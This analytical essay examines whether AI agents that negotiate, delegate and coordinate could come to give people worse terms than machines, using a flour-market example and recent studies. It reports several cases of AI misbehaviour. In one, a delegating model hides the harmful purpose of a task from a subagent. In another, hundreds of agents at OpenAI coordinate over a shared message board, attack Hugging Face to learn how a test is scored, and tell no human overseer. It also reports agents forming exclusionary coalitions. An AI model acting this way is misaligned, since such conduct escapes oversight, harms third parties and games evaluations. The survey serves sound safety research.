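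How much money a weak agent loses may depend on whether it is buying or selling. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate over cars, electronics and houses. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the best and worst buyers' discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the choice of seller changed the discount by up to 14.9 points. In this experiment, a wholesaler selling through a poor agent would have lost much more than a baker buying through one. These are old models, though, and all the sellers knew the wholesale cost while the buyers did not.

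People with equally good models could still get unequal results, because some people instruct their agents better than others. Zhu and colleagues found that agents with a large budget tended to settle too early, even though they had been told to get the lowest price. A baker who allows £120 for a pallet might therefore pay more than one who sets a limit of £100.

*Agentic Interactions* (2026) had people write instructions for agents that then bought and sold on their behalf. Results varied at least as much as when people negotiated directly, and who had written the instructions often mattered more than the information or code the agents shared. The writer's gender and personality helped predict the outcome, although the agents did not know these traits. The study calls the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency".

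This seems to conflict with Project Deal, where instructions to bargain hard made no clear difference. But that result concerns only one aspect of the instructions. Claude also interviewed every participant before the company wrote the agents' prompts, which may have removed much of the difference in fluency. If so, public agents that interview their users could help people who would write poor instructions on their own.

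Inequality between agents is not in itself a class convention. Haiku may simply have bargained less well, without other agents treating it differently because of its name. But the inequality could become a convention if other agents learned that Haiku accepts less and then demanded more from every agent with its name. If everyone had an agent, the tag "human" would disappear from the market, but people with cheap agents might end up in the same position as people who previously had none.

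One proposal to protect people with weaker agents could reinforce the division. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* discusses credentials that would let people limit their agents to dealing with agents of similar capability. A baker with a basic agent would then avoid the strongest negotiating agents, but might also lose access to the wholesalers that use them. Every other agent could also use the credential to reliably identify who has a weak agent.

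## What changes when AI agents hire other AI agents

An AI agent that a wholesaler instructs to make a deal may hire a second agent, which may hire a third. In such a delegation chain, each agent takes its instructions from the one before, and only the first takes them from a person. The objection that a class convention is only a conflict between people is easiest to accept when the wholesaler's own agent makes the deal. One reply is that in a long chain, no person really controls how the last agent treats its counterparts. Delegation games give each principal a single agent, so they don't cover this case.

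### One purchase, link by link

Suppose the owner of a large bakery wants flour for the next three months. Some mills sell through agents, and at others the miller types the messages. The purchase might go like this:

1. The owner tells agent A how much flour to buy and the most it may pay, and adds that it must treat human suppliers the same as the rest.
2. A hires agent B to find suppliers and writes a brief for it.
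3. B hires agent C to negotiate with the mills and writes another brief.
4. C agrees prices and reports to B, which sends A a summary.
5. A checks the summary and tells the owner what the flour cost.

Either brief can omit the requirement about human suppliers. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) measured such omissions in a system where a lead agent delegates coding and other work to agents it appoints, called subagents. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the lead agent had a required detail but passed it to no subagent. The count covers only details that are easy to trace, so the true number may be higher.

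The bakery's owner chooses A, but usually not B or C. According to Anthropic's documentation, the coding agent Claude Code chooses subagents based on short descriptions of when to use each one, though users can restrict the choice to a list. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes open markets in which agents bid for tasks. In such a market, C could belong to a company the owner has never heard of.

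Information also gets lost when subagents report back. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a lead agent asked a subagent for growth figures from the World Bank's website. The site blocked automated visitors, but the subagent didn't report this, and the lead agent kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Similarly, C might report only the average price it paid, and the owner would never learn that it paid human millers £93 a pallet and the other mills £95.

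Perhaps nobody in the chain can notice the difference. A has an agreement with B, and B has one with C, but A has none with C. Tomašev and colleagues point out that B may not want A to know who its supplier is. They suggest that B should check C's work and send A a signed report, so that A only has to judge how well B checks. But B will look for unequal treatment only if its brief includes this. If B sends C to the human millers and another agent to the remaining mills, neither negotiator sees both sets of prices.

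An agent that did see both might still say nothing. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of orders people carry out without thinking. They argue that for current AI agents, this zone includes every request that does not trigger a safety rule. An instruction to offer human millers £93 would probably fall inside it. Small misunderstandings can therefore pass down a long chain of agents without being questioned. Tomašev and colleagues propose building agents that stop at ambiguous requests and challenge them or ask a human. But if agents ask too often, people start approving requests without reading them.

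### How quickly an instruction disappears

Suppose each link in a chain of AI agents hiring other agents has an independent 95% chance of preserving the owner's requirement, and an agent that never received the requirement cannot restore it. The chance that the requirement is preserved across ten links is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Checks change this result considerably. The table compares a chain with no checks, a chain with a check at every link, and a chain with a single check at the end. Each check finds and repairs four out of five losses.

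| Links | No checks | Check at every link | One check at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 90% | 98% | 98% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 92% |

One check at the end does as well as ten along the way because it can catch a loss wherever it happened. But the checker needs the owner's original instruction and the price each mill received. Checks also cost money, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents competing on price and speed have an incentive to skip them.

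The figure of 0.95 is an assumption, but it is close to a measured one. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) estimates from 1,012 records of AI agents working together that about one brief in sixteen leads to work that misses its target. That gives a probability of success of 0.939 for one brief and 0.53 for all of ten. The estimate probably overstates the loss, partly because runs that go wrong produce more briefs. Work can also miss its target for many reasons unrelated to how the agent treats suppliers.

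The weaker assumption is that failures are independent. Failures became more common as the number of briefs rose, as independence implies, but the evidence comes mostly from one software framework. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) found errors when the subagent was a weaker model than the agent that hired it, but delegation added none when both were the same strong model. The loss may therefore depend more on the weakest agent in the chain than on the number of links.

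An instruction can also reach agents directly instead of being passed from one agent to the next. In Claude Code, a user can set a subagent to start without the user's own standing instructions, but an organisation's policy files still reach most subagents directly. If the bakery put its rule about human suppliers in such a file, the rule would be about as likely to reach the tenth agent as the first.

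Extra agents can make the work more thorough. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had six models review sets of files, either alone or with subagents. With subagents, average file coverage rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and average reading depth from 67.0% to 87.3%. The subagents in this task did extra reading, whereas in the arithmetic above each extra agent only adds another chance to lose something.

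### How deep chains were in 2026

Some agent systems cannot form a chain because they use only one agent. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Wei, 2026) examined 70 agent projects that were publicly available in March 2026 and found both single-agent systems and systems that supported hierarchies of subagents.

Several popular tools allow chains but limit their depth. *Claude Code and Agent SDK Subagents*, by rickhigh, quotes release notes that allow up to five levels below the main agent in Claude Code. Counting the owner's instruction to the main agent, that makes at most six links instead of ten. If each link preserves a requirement 95% of the time, six links would preserve it 74% of the time. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex CLI removes delegation tools at a set depth, and OpenClaw's documentation describes a similar limit.

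Delegation is shallower still in real use, where He found it in only 7.8% of sessions. The rate depends heavily on the model and the task. On the accounting tasks in *APEX-Accounting* (2026), Claude Fable 5 used subagents in 89% of its runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 did so in 12% to 13%.

Systems tend to grow by adding subagents that work side by side. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) reports that, in one comparison, the average number of subagents rose from about 16 on easier coding tasks to about 68 on harder ones. There is less reason to add levels of delegation, since *When to Use Subagents* (2026) found that greater depth did not reliably improve results.

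Much of this evidence comes from coding tools, where one user or company controls the whole chain. Chains that span more than one company, like the one that buys the flour, could be longer, but nobody appears to have published counts of them.

### What one hand-off did to six models

A single step of delegation can change behaviour a great deal. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave six models 49 harmful tasks. In one condition, a model received each task directly. In another, one copy of the model received the task and could delegate it to a second copy, which saw only the first copy's instruction.

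With delegation, the share of tasks carried out in full rose for four models and fell for two. It rose from 30.6% to 77.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and fell from 20.4% to 4.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the increases occur because the delegating copy acts as if it had handed over responsibility along with the task, and because the second copy obeys another agent more readily than it obeys a user. The delegating copy can also hide a task's purpose when it rewrites the instructions. GPT-5's instructions to its second copy kept the harmful purpose in only 2% of tasks, yet the second copy carried out 37% of the tasks in full.

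Part of the increase came from pressure on the delegating copy, such as a tight deadline, rather than from delegation itself. Without that pressure, DeepSeek's rate was 46.9%, so the pressure accounted for about two thirds of its increase. Warning the delegating copy that it would be held responsible for everything its subagent did reduced DeepSeek's rate to 22.4%. The same warning raised GPT-5's rate from 36.7% to 53.1%, but that is a difference of only eight tasks out of 49.

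The experiment provides little direct evidence about class conventions. One of its seven categories includes discriminatory automated decisions, but none concerns agents that give humans worse terms than machines. It measures whether models refuse openly harmful requests, and few models would refuse a request to offer a miller £93. The chain also had only one link between agents, so the results do not show whether the effect grows in longer chains.

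### Who answers for the last agent

If C treats human millers badly, the owner can say that nobody told C to do so, and B's operator can say that it only passed on a brief. Tomašev and colleagues call this an "accountability vacuum", since nobody can expect a user to audit an agent many steps away. They propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either take on full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority.

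The second option returns the decision to a person. The first mainly protects the bakery's owner by insuring them against subagents' mistakes. It helps a human miller only if the miller has a claim against someone.

The law already deals with human subagents. Under American common law, according to Kolt, an agent generally may appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or if an emergency makes it impossible to ask. The agent is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. But only people, organisations and other bodies with legal capacity count as agents in this sense, so A and B cannot carry that responsibility themselves. Kolt leaves open whether an AI subagent should have to disclose facts to the human principal or only to the agent that appointed it.

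Even when a long chain of agents causes harm, courts could still hold the owner or the companies that supply the agents liable. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025), an owner who chose an agent carelessly could be liable for negligent selection. If that agent then chose another, a court would more likely ask whether the owner had supervised the first agent properly. If a court cannot work out who caused what, it may hold each party liable for the full harm.

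However, this works only if the law recognises a wrong. A buyer is usually free to offer different sellers different prices, so a miller who gets £2 less for a pallet than another miller may have no case, whether the buyer used one agent or ten.

People can lose control over the deal and still receive the gains from it. Companies have long relied on similar chains of delegation. A supermarket's shareholders depend on directors, who depend on managers, who depend on buyers, and the shareholders still make money. Likewise, the bakery keeps what C saves on human millers, minus any fees to the companies that run the agents.

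A human buyer who cheats suppliers can lose a job or a reputation, though, and an AI agent has neither. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that penalties fall on the organisation and not on the model that chose the action. Because the organisation is liable, it needs controls that work before the agent acts. One such control is a rule that the process proposing an action can't be the only one to approve and audit it. Another agent could review C's offers before the millers saw them and compare the terms for humans with the terms for machines.

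Software can also record every message in a chain of agents, which no company can do with its staff's conversations, but the records can be hard to use. *Transect* (2026) describes one run with 131 separately logged sessions, in which researchers needed a special tool to work out which agents had read files that others had written. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes a logging format that would let auditors reconstruct who delegated what to whom. Wei found that audit systems strong enough for high-stakes use were rare. For the flour, it would be enough to record the price of each deal and whether the seller was a human or an agent.

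### Why depth alone gives no direction

If an instruction to treat human millers equally is lost, C treats them as it would have without the instruction, which is not necessarily worse. The table shows the average price human millers would get with the chain of ten links without checks, where an instruction arrives 60% of the time. Other mills get £95 throughout.

| Price the owner wants for human millers | Price C offers them without instructions | Average price |
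|---|---|---|
| £95 | £95 | £95.00 |
| £95 | £93 | £94.20 |
| £95 | £97 | £95.80 |
| £93 | £95 | £93.80 |

In the first row, the chain is long and orders get lost along it, but the millers are unaffected. In the third row, they gain from the loss of control. In the last row, the owner wants to underpay humans, and the chain protects them somewhat because a biased order is as likely to get lost as a fair one.

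Existing evidence does not settle which row is most realistic. In Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum games, most models favoured humans, but at least one did the opposite. Ying and colleagues studied a different question and also found that results varied by model, with the same hand-off making some models more harmful and others less.

The calculation assumes that all instructions get lost equally often, which may be wrong. Everyone in the chain can see the price of flour, and A may judge B by it, but the bill doesn't show whether suppliers were treated equally. Agents might therefore pass on "buy cheaply" more reliably than "treat human suppliers equally". A longer chain would then bargain harder with any seller who gives in. Humans would get worse terms than machines only if they gave in more easily, or if C expected them to.

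A long chain of delegation could still help a class convention spread. Suppose 1,000 bakeries give their agents different instructions about human millers, and each instruction passes through ten links without checks. About 400 of the negotiating agents would fall back on their own habits. If those agents all ran on the same model, 400 owners with different wishes would end up with the same behaviour. By default, subagents in Claude Code run on the same model as the agent that appointed them, so a whole chain could easily run on one model. Whether that model's habit would favour or disfavour humans depends on influences outside the chain, such as how its developer trained it.

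## Where incentives that no principal intended could come from

When an agent never receives its principal's instructions, something else shapes its behaviour. This suggests a second reply to the objection that class conventions are only conflicts between people. Groups of agents could face agent-level incentives, meaning pressures that none of their principals intended, and these might lead them to treat people worse. Such incentives could come from rewards in training, reputation among agents, budgets that agents control, or markets that keep some agents and drop others.

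An agent-level incentive supports the risk claim only if it makes agents prefer each other to people, and some could do the opposite.

### Rewards for speed

Developers train agents partly by scoring their attempts and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may leave out something the developer wanted. Tomašev and colleagues call this reward misspecification, and note that a system can then score well in ways that defeat its designers' purpose.

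A reward for speed could put people at a disadvantage because they answer slowly. Suppose a developer rewards a sales agent for the price it gets, minus 10p for every minute a deal takes. An AI buyer needs one minute, and a baker who is also serving customers needs 21. The agent then scores as much for selling flour to the AI buyer at £95 as for selling it to the baker at £97. These are the same prices as in the flour market, but no convention or loyalty to machines produces them. A baker as fast as the AI buyer would pay £95, and an AI agent as slow as the baker would pay £97.

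Researchers could test whether speed causes the gap in prices by delaying the AI buyers' replies until they take as long as people's. If the gap closes, speed is the cause.

The penalty may not reflect any real cost to the wholesaler, since software can hold many conversations at once. In that case the wholesaler could ask for a better reward. But an agent with a deadline may have good reason to avoid slow negotiations. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), coding agents negotiated for time on a shared computer. When negotiating counted towards their deadlines, some agents treated it as lost time and stopped taking part. All the parties were AI agents, and they would presumably have avoided slower human negotiators even more.

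Once talks have begun, however, an agent's impatience can help the slower side. If an agent loses 10p for each minute of delay and expects to wait ten more minutes for a reply, it gains by immediately conceding anything less than £1. In the first two tasks of one SCARCE experiment, agents close to their deadlines bid an average of 101 and 131 credits, while agents with more time bid 46 and 39. A reward for speed could therefore lead agents to avoid dealing with people when possible, but to offer better terms to the people they do have to deal with.

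Tomašev and colleagues suggest that AI workers are easier to contract with and monitor on routine tasks, but that the checks needed for high-stakes work could make a human cheaper.

### Reputation and favours

Agents that deal with strangers may consult a score based on past deals. A cautious scoring system might add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record, so that a single good deal doesn't produce a perfect score. A baker with three successful deals out of three would then score 4/5, or 80%. An AI buyer with 300 out of 300 would score 301/302, or 99.7%. Neither has ever let a seller down, but the baker looks riskier because people make fewer deals than AI agents do.

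This is statistical discrimination, and it would shrink as the baker's record grew. Reputation would support a class convention more directly if agents lost standing for treating people well, as those who deal with outsiders do in Pęski and Szentes's model.

SCARCE offers evidence that agents care about their reputations without being told to. In each run, five agents sharing one machine had to rebuild programs without seeing the source code, so they could learn what a program did only by running it. Each agent started with 1,000 credits and had 25 minutes per task. Before each turn on the machine, agents said how much time they wanted and made a bid. They could exchange private messages before voting on the order. They were instructed to decide mainly by the bids.

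Recent models added rules of their own. Kumar and colleagues call these rules emergent institutions if the agents devised them and they lasted beyond the round in which they formed. The table shows the percentage of negotiation rounds with each kind of behaviour, as classified by language models.

| Model | Returning favours | Forming coalitions | Protecting a reputation | Excluding others through a coalition |
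|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 14 | 30 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 18 | 27 | 6 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21 | 16 | 1 | 6 |

Four older or smaller models showed almost none of this. GLM-5.3 showed no exclusion, and the rest of the pattern disappeared when its agents could not remember earlier rounds. One agent reasoned that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment" and gave up an advantage to keep a promise.

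Another agent proposed settling ties by task number, lowest first, and a later agent cited this as the established rule. The rule gave agents with lower numbers better terms because of an arbitrary tag, which has no bearing on who needs the machine. It did not create a lasting class of losers, because every agent got a new task and number in the next part of the run.

Coalitions come closer to creating an incentive that no principal intended. In an exclusionary coalition, an agent gives a place to its partner although others have an equally good claim. But no people took part, so the agents left out were also AI agents. Kumar and colleagues worry that users of cheap agents would lose out if those agents could not join the coalitions of better ones. A person in the queue might also be left out, because an agent with 25 minutes gains little from a partner who takes hours to return a favour.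 The coalitions were also fragile, and some ended in bidding wars.

### Budgets that agents control

A firm might let its agent keep a balance so that the agent can buy data, computing time or help from other agents without asking. The agent could then spend the money in ways its principal never considered, such as repaying a favour. Much of what it needs would come from other software, so agents might trade with each other a great deal, though that alone would not change what human businesses pay for goods such as flour.

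A budget is more worrying if it lets an agent build up a permanent advantage, as groups do in O'Connor's models. Kumar and colleagues tested this by giving one of the five agents 500 extra credits. With GLM-5.3, the richer agent came first in 45% of the rounds it entered while it had more than two thirds of its budget left, but in only 11% once it had less than a third. It spent heavily early on and lost its lead. With some other language models, the advantage lasted.

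Agents may also give up resources for each other, as GPT-5.6 Sol did for its "continuation" in Perrault and Wilder's fictional environment. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 provides less artificial evidence, although the resource was computing time rather than money.

### The message board at OpenAI

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some discovered they could leave messages for each other in a shared software store.

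The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

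The main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Agents had soon worked out how to produce the required data without using the intended flaw, but they believed a scorer would read their records and reject this. METR had AI systems examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The AI systems classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

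The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI ran no such check, and the data alone would have earned full marks. Hundreds of agents therefore acted on an incentive that no principal had intended and that did not exist. A sales agent could also act on a false belief about what its developer rewards, and correcting the actual reward might not help.

The agents also organised themselves. In a random sample of 30, nine had received work from one self-appointed coordinator, directly or through others. Agents announced "HOLD" to stop others from changing something and "VETO" to block a plan. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. One agent with a large remaining budget considered ending its run early for this purpose, and others urged it to go ahead. METR saw little sign of agents benefiting from others' work without contributing.

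This is strong evidence that agents can coordinate, and even make sacrifices for each other, when nobody has asked them to. But the agents were not bargaining with people and had no chance to offer them worse terms than they offered machines, so it is not evidence of a norm against humans. The agents had similar problems, often ran on the same model, and could use each other's discoveries, which may be enough to explain why they helped each other.

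In one case, a group norm protected a person. An agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, but first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email because it would be unwanted contact or manipulation, and the first agent complied.

The agents' silence towards their human overseers is more troubling. METR's search found only a handful that considered alerting a person, and none that did. Some regarded the board as the authority to report to. Others reasoned that reporting was not part of their task or that they had no way to do it. If agents in a market behaved the same way, a convention that worked against people could spread without any agent telling a person, even if none had meant to hide it.

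METR could not rule out having missed important behaviour, because its researchers relied on AI systems to read most of the records. The investigation also did not examine how training produced the behaviour, so it cannot show that rewards caused it.

### Markets that keep the most profitable agents

An agent can come to dominate a market even if nobody understands why it does well. Suppose a pallet of flour is worth £90 to a wholesaler, and one in ten of its customers is a person who will pay £97. An agent that charges everyone £95 makes £5 per pallet. An agent that charges these people £97 and everyone else £95 makes £5.20 on average, or 4% more. If firms copy agents in proportion to their profits, the ratio of the second kind to the first grows by 4% at every review. Starting from 1% of all agents, the second kind would make up half after about 117 reviews, which would take almost ten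 years if firms review their agents monthly and just over two if weekly.

The firms don't need to know that their new agents charge people more. But the result depends on people accepting the higher price. If people refused to pay more than £95, the second kind of agent would make only £4.50 on average and would die out. In this example, selection strengthens an existing convention but does not decide which class loses.

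Unintended incentives could also come from how firms select agents. If firms kept the agents that closed the most deals, regardless of price, they would end up keeping the least demanding ones. If they counted deals per hour, agents that avoided slow customers would have the advantage.

Hendrycks (2023) makes a much broader argument of this kind in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that some differences help them survive and multiply, and that copies inherit those differences. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet these conditions, that competition will weaken human control over which systems survive, and that selfish agents will then spread. "Selfish" here means behaving in ways that help an agent's own kind multiply at others' expense, with or without selfish intent. For example, an agent instructed not to get caught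 breaking the law has more options than one instructed never to break it.

People and AI systems can trade favours while each has something to offer, but Hendrycks expects systems far more capable than people to gain little from them and to cooperate with each other instead. Selection can also favour helping relatives, because relatives share inherited traits. AI systems are much more closely related to each other than to humans, so Hendrycks expects any such tendency to work against humans as a class.

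The point about favours does not yet apply to the flour market, because bakers have money that wholesalers want. Whether the point about relatives applies depends on who decides which agents get copied. If a wholesaler's agent gave a £2 discount to a copy of itself, the wholesaler would lose £2 and might switch to a different model. Favouring copies would help a model spread only if its customers also benefited, perhaps because two copies agree faster.

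### Whether AI agents evolve or are bred

Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objects that Hendrycks draws extreme conclusions from verbal arguments, although biology and economics have many formal models to build on. The flour example supports this objection, since changing one assumption about what people will pay reverses the result.

Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development resembles the breeding of domestic animals more than evolution in the wild. Engineers choose which systems to copy, can plan large changes in advance, and borrow ideas from competitors. Breeders can select for obedience. Competition also doesn't have to make products more dangerous. Airlines, for example, compete for passengers who care about safety, and flying has become much safer. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems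 would be a grave danger if they escaped human control and competed to reproduce.

Boudry and Friederich's argument is more reassuring about power-hungry machines than about class conventions. Airline passengers can punish an unsafe airline by choosing another, but in the flour market the wholesaler chooses the agent and the baker pays the surcharge, so the wholesaler has no reason to reject an agent that charges it. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", because people can also breed aggressive dogs or build lethal weapons.

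A later exchange concerned how long humans will control this process. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens without them. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that present systems are fully domesticated, and that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because its success does not affect whether it gets copied. Müller and colleagues counter that deception already emerges from training, and that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour. Boudry accepts the point about judging by behaviour but notes that animal breeders managed for millennia without understanding genetics.

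Boudry's claim about deployed models may not hold for commercial agents. If firms drop agents that earn too little, or developers train new models on records of profitable deals, market success affects which behaviour survives. This can happen while humans fully control copying, so a class convention could arise without an ecosystem scenario.

### Losing influence without a convention

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans could lose influence over society if current trends and incentives continue, even without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or a hostile system. This argument depends less on how individual agents behave, because people would lose out when institutions no longer needed them, even if every agent offered everyone the same terms.

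The argument suggests why a class convention could do more harm later, but it is not evidence that one will form. People whose work is no longer in demand have less to fall back on if a deal fails, and in bargaining models this usually weakens their position.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and their expectations can change events. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to, and people who expect AI to disempower them may similarly act before it does. Bakers who noticed that machines were overcharging them could refuse to pay, demand a law or buy from one another.

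Jedlička's paper makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. It lists lock-in and people's attachment to AI among the forces involved. A convention that costs each baker £2 a pallet might also be too small, or too hard to see, to provoke a movement.

### Whether this is just misalignment

A sceptic can accept all of these mechanisms and still deny that they amount to anything new. An AI system that pursues something other than what its developers or users intended is usually called misaligned. Examples include an agent that avoids slow customers because of a badly designed reward and one that attacks another company to learn how a test is scored. On this view, developers should fix the individual agents, and the idea of an agent-level incentive adds nothing.

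In the OpenAI incident, the fault was present in individual agents, many of which recognised that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway. But the group made it worse. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. One of them acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Testing agents in isolation would miss the influence of peers.

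SCARCE is harder to classify. An agent that gives up its turn to keep a promise may be neglecting its own task, or it may be building goodwill that will help with its next task. Kumar and colleagues do not claim that all the behaviour they found is misalignment, and they have not established whether the institutions improved or worsened results overall.

The sceptic's account fits class conventions worst. Suppose a wholesaler wants the highest profit, and its agent charges people £97 because they pay it. The agent is doing what its principal wants, so by Sourbut and colleagues' measures it can be perfectly aligned and capable. As in the demand game, neither side is making a mistake, and correcting one agent would only cost its owner money.

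The sceptic could reply that a well-aligned agent should also be fair to the people it deals with. That standard is reasonable, but it differs from serving the principal, and many agents would have to follow it at once to change the convention.

### Agents that each pass the test

Even a fairness test before release might not catch the problem. A developer might give its agent the same order twice, once from a human and once from an AI buyer, and release the agent only if both get the same price. An agent with no initial bias would pass. If it then builds up a record of people accepting £97 and AI buyers holding out for £95, it has a reason to charge people more.

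Existing experiments support parts of this story. In Chen's experiment, GPT-6 Astra picked up favouritism from reading a history of it. In the naming game, groups came to favour letters that individual agents had not preferred. Neither experiment involved bargaining with people.

A direct demonstration could work as follows:

1. Researchers test every agent alone, without a history, and keep only those that treat humans and AI buyers alike.
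2. They place copies of these agents in many separate markets, where the agents keep records and bargain repeatedly with both groups. Replies from both groups take equally long.
3. They compare the terms each group gets once prices have settled.
4. They erase the records and repeat the first test.

If some markets favoured humans and others favoured AI buyers, and the agents passed the first test again after losing their records, the unequal terms would have come from their shared history rather than a fixed bias. If every market favoured AI buyers, the agents might have a bias that the first test missed, or the human buyers might bargain differently. Swapping the labels, so that AI buyers appeared to be human, would help distinguish these two explanations.

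Developers could also add unequal histories to their tests before release and fail any agent that started charging humans more after reading one. Ordinary alignment work would then cover much of the problem, but only if developers agreed that such an agent was doing something wrong even though its principal had asked for the best price.

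## How large the loss to people could be and whether it would last

A class convention costs people money only in deals where an AI agent negotiates the terms. In late 2026 such deals were still rare in shops, but large companies had begun using agents to negotiate with suppliers.

### Where AI agents already make deals

Agents placed far more shopping orders in 2026 than in 2025. Forter, a fraud-prevention company, reports in *Agentic BFCM* (2026) that in the week of Black Friday, agent orders at the online stores it serves were 197 times their level in the previous peak season. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases.

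However, a large multiple of a tiny number can still be small. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that AI assistants brought in less than 1% of retailers' web traffic and only 23% of adults trusted AI to handle transactions for them. When the payment company Visa sent 22 AI agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57% of the shopping trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion.

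Larger figures usually count something else. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to American retailers rose by 91% in a year, but this counts people who clicked on a link. The Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Data* (2026) gives a forecast of $75.8 billion in "AI-driven" sales for the same shopping week. That is more than the $48.6 billion Adobe recorded for all US online spending, so the forecast must cover a wider market or a longer period. It probably also includes sales where AI played only a small part. EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) puts AI-driven commerce at just under $50 billion for 2026, about 3% of American online sales, and projects 15% by 2030.

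Even agents that place orders themselves seldom bargain. In the last week of November, 80% of agents' orders on Forter's network went through stores' ordinary web pages, where the agent fills the basket and pays as a person would. The share was 15% in early September, and it rose mainly because Meta's new agent, Muse, shops this way.

Bargaining is more common in corporate procurement. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, many of them presumably represented by people rather than agents. Boeing and BP use similar services. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that close supplier deals in large numbers, while companies are still deciding how much authority to give them. Individuals have such tools too. On the Chinese second-hand marketplace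 Xianyu, an agent can haggle for a seller.

A convention against humans is more likely in freelance work than in advertising auctions, because freelance pay is often negotiable and the worker is plainly a person. In the automated auctions where advertisers have long bought space, a fixed rule sets the price and nobody bargains. There appears to be no public count of freelance jobs whose pay an AI agent negotiated.

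Experimental markets remain small or simulated. In Anthropic's Project Deal, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the run whose deals were honored. One international competition ran more than 180,000 negotiations, but only between AI agents.

### A rough calculation of the loss

No one has measured a class convention among AI agents, so the size of the loss has to come from assumptions. This calculation is only an illustration:

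1. A convention lowers a person's share of the pie from 5 to 3 out of 10. The pie is the surplus, meaning the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept, so the person loses 20% of the surplus.
2. The surplus is 10% of the price, so the person loses 2% of the price. The flour market roughly fits this, with £10 to divide and an extra £2 on a pallet that would otherwise cost £95.
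3. People do 5% of their spending in deals of this kind, so they lose 0.1% of their spending.

A household that spends £30,000 a year would lose £30. The table shows the loss as a percentage of all spending, with one assumption changed at a time.

| Assumption | Low | Starting value | High | Loss if low | Loss if high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the surplus that the person loses | 7% | 20% | 50% | 0.035% | 0.25% |
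| Surplus as a percentage of the price | 2% | 10% | 100% | 0.02% | 1% |
| Spending negotiated with such agents | 0.1% | 5% | 50% | 0.002% | 1% |

Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the loss, so the uncertainty in the estimate depends on how far each could be from its starting value. The share of the surplus that a person loses has the narrowest range. Somebody who would otherwise get half of the surplus can't lose more than that half, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that the split moved by 7 to 18 percentage points when two companies' models swapped the roles of buyer and seller. A shift of 20 points is therefore slightly more than the choice of model already produces.

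The surplus is harder to estimate. On a pallet of flour with many suppliers, it may be a few per cent of the price. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a restaurant market and assumed that a meal was worth twice its average price to the customer. On that assumption, the surplus is at least as large as the price if the restaurant covers its costs.

The amount of spending is the most uncertain, since its high value is 500 times its low one. The starting value of 5% is far above anything in the figures for 2026. If EMARKETER's entire $50 billion had gone through negotiation, and every buyer had carried the losing tag, a 2% loss would have been $1 billion, or 0.06% of American online sales. On EMARKETER's projection for 2030, the same 2% loss would be $6 billion, or 0.3%.

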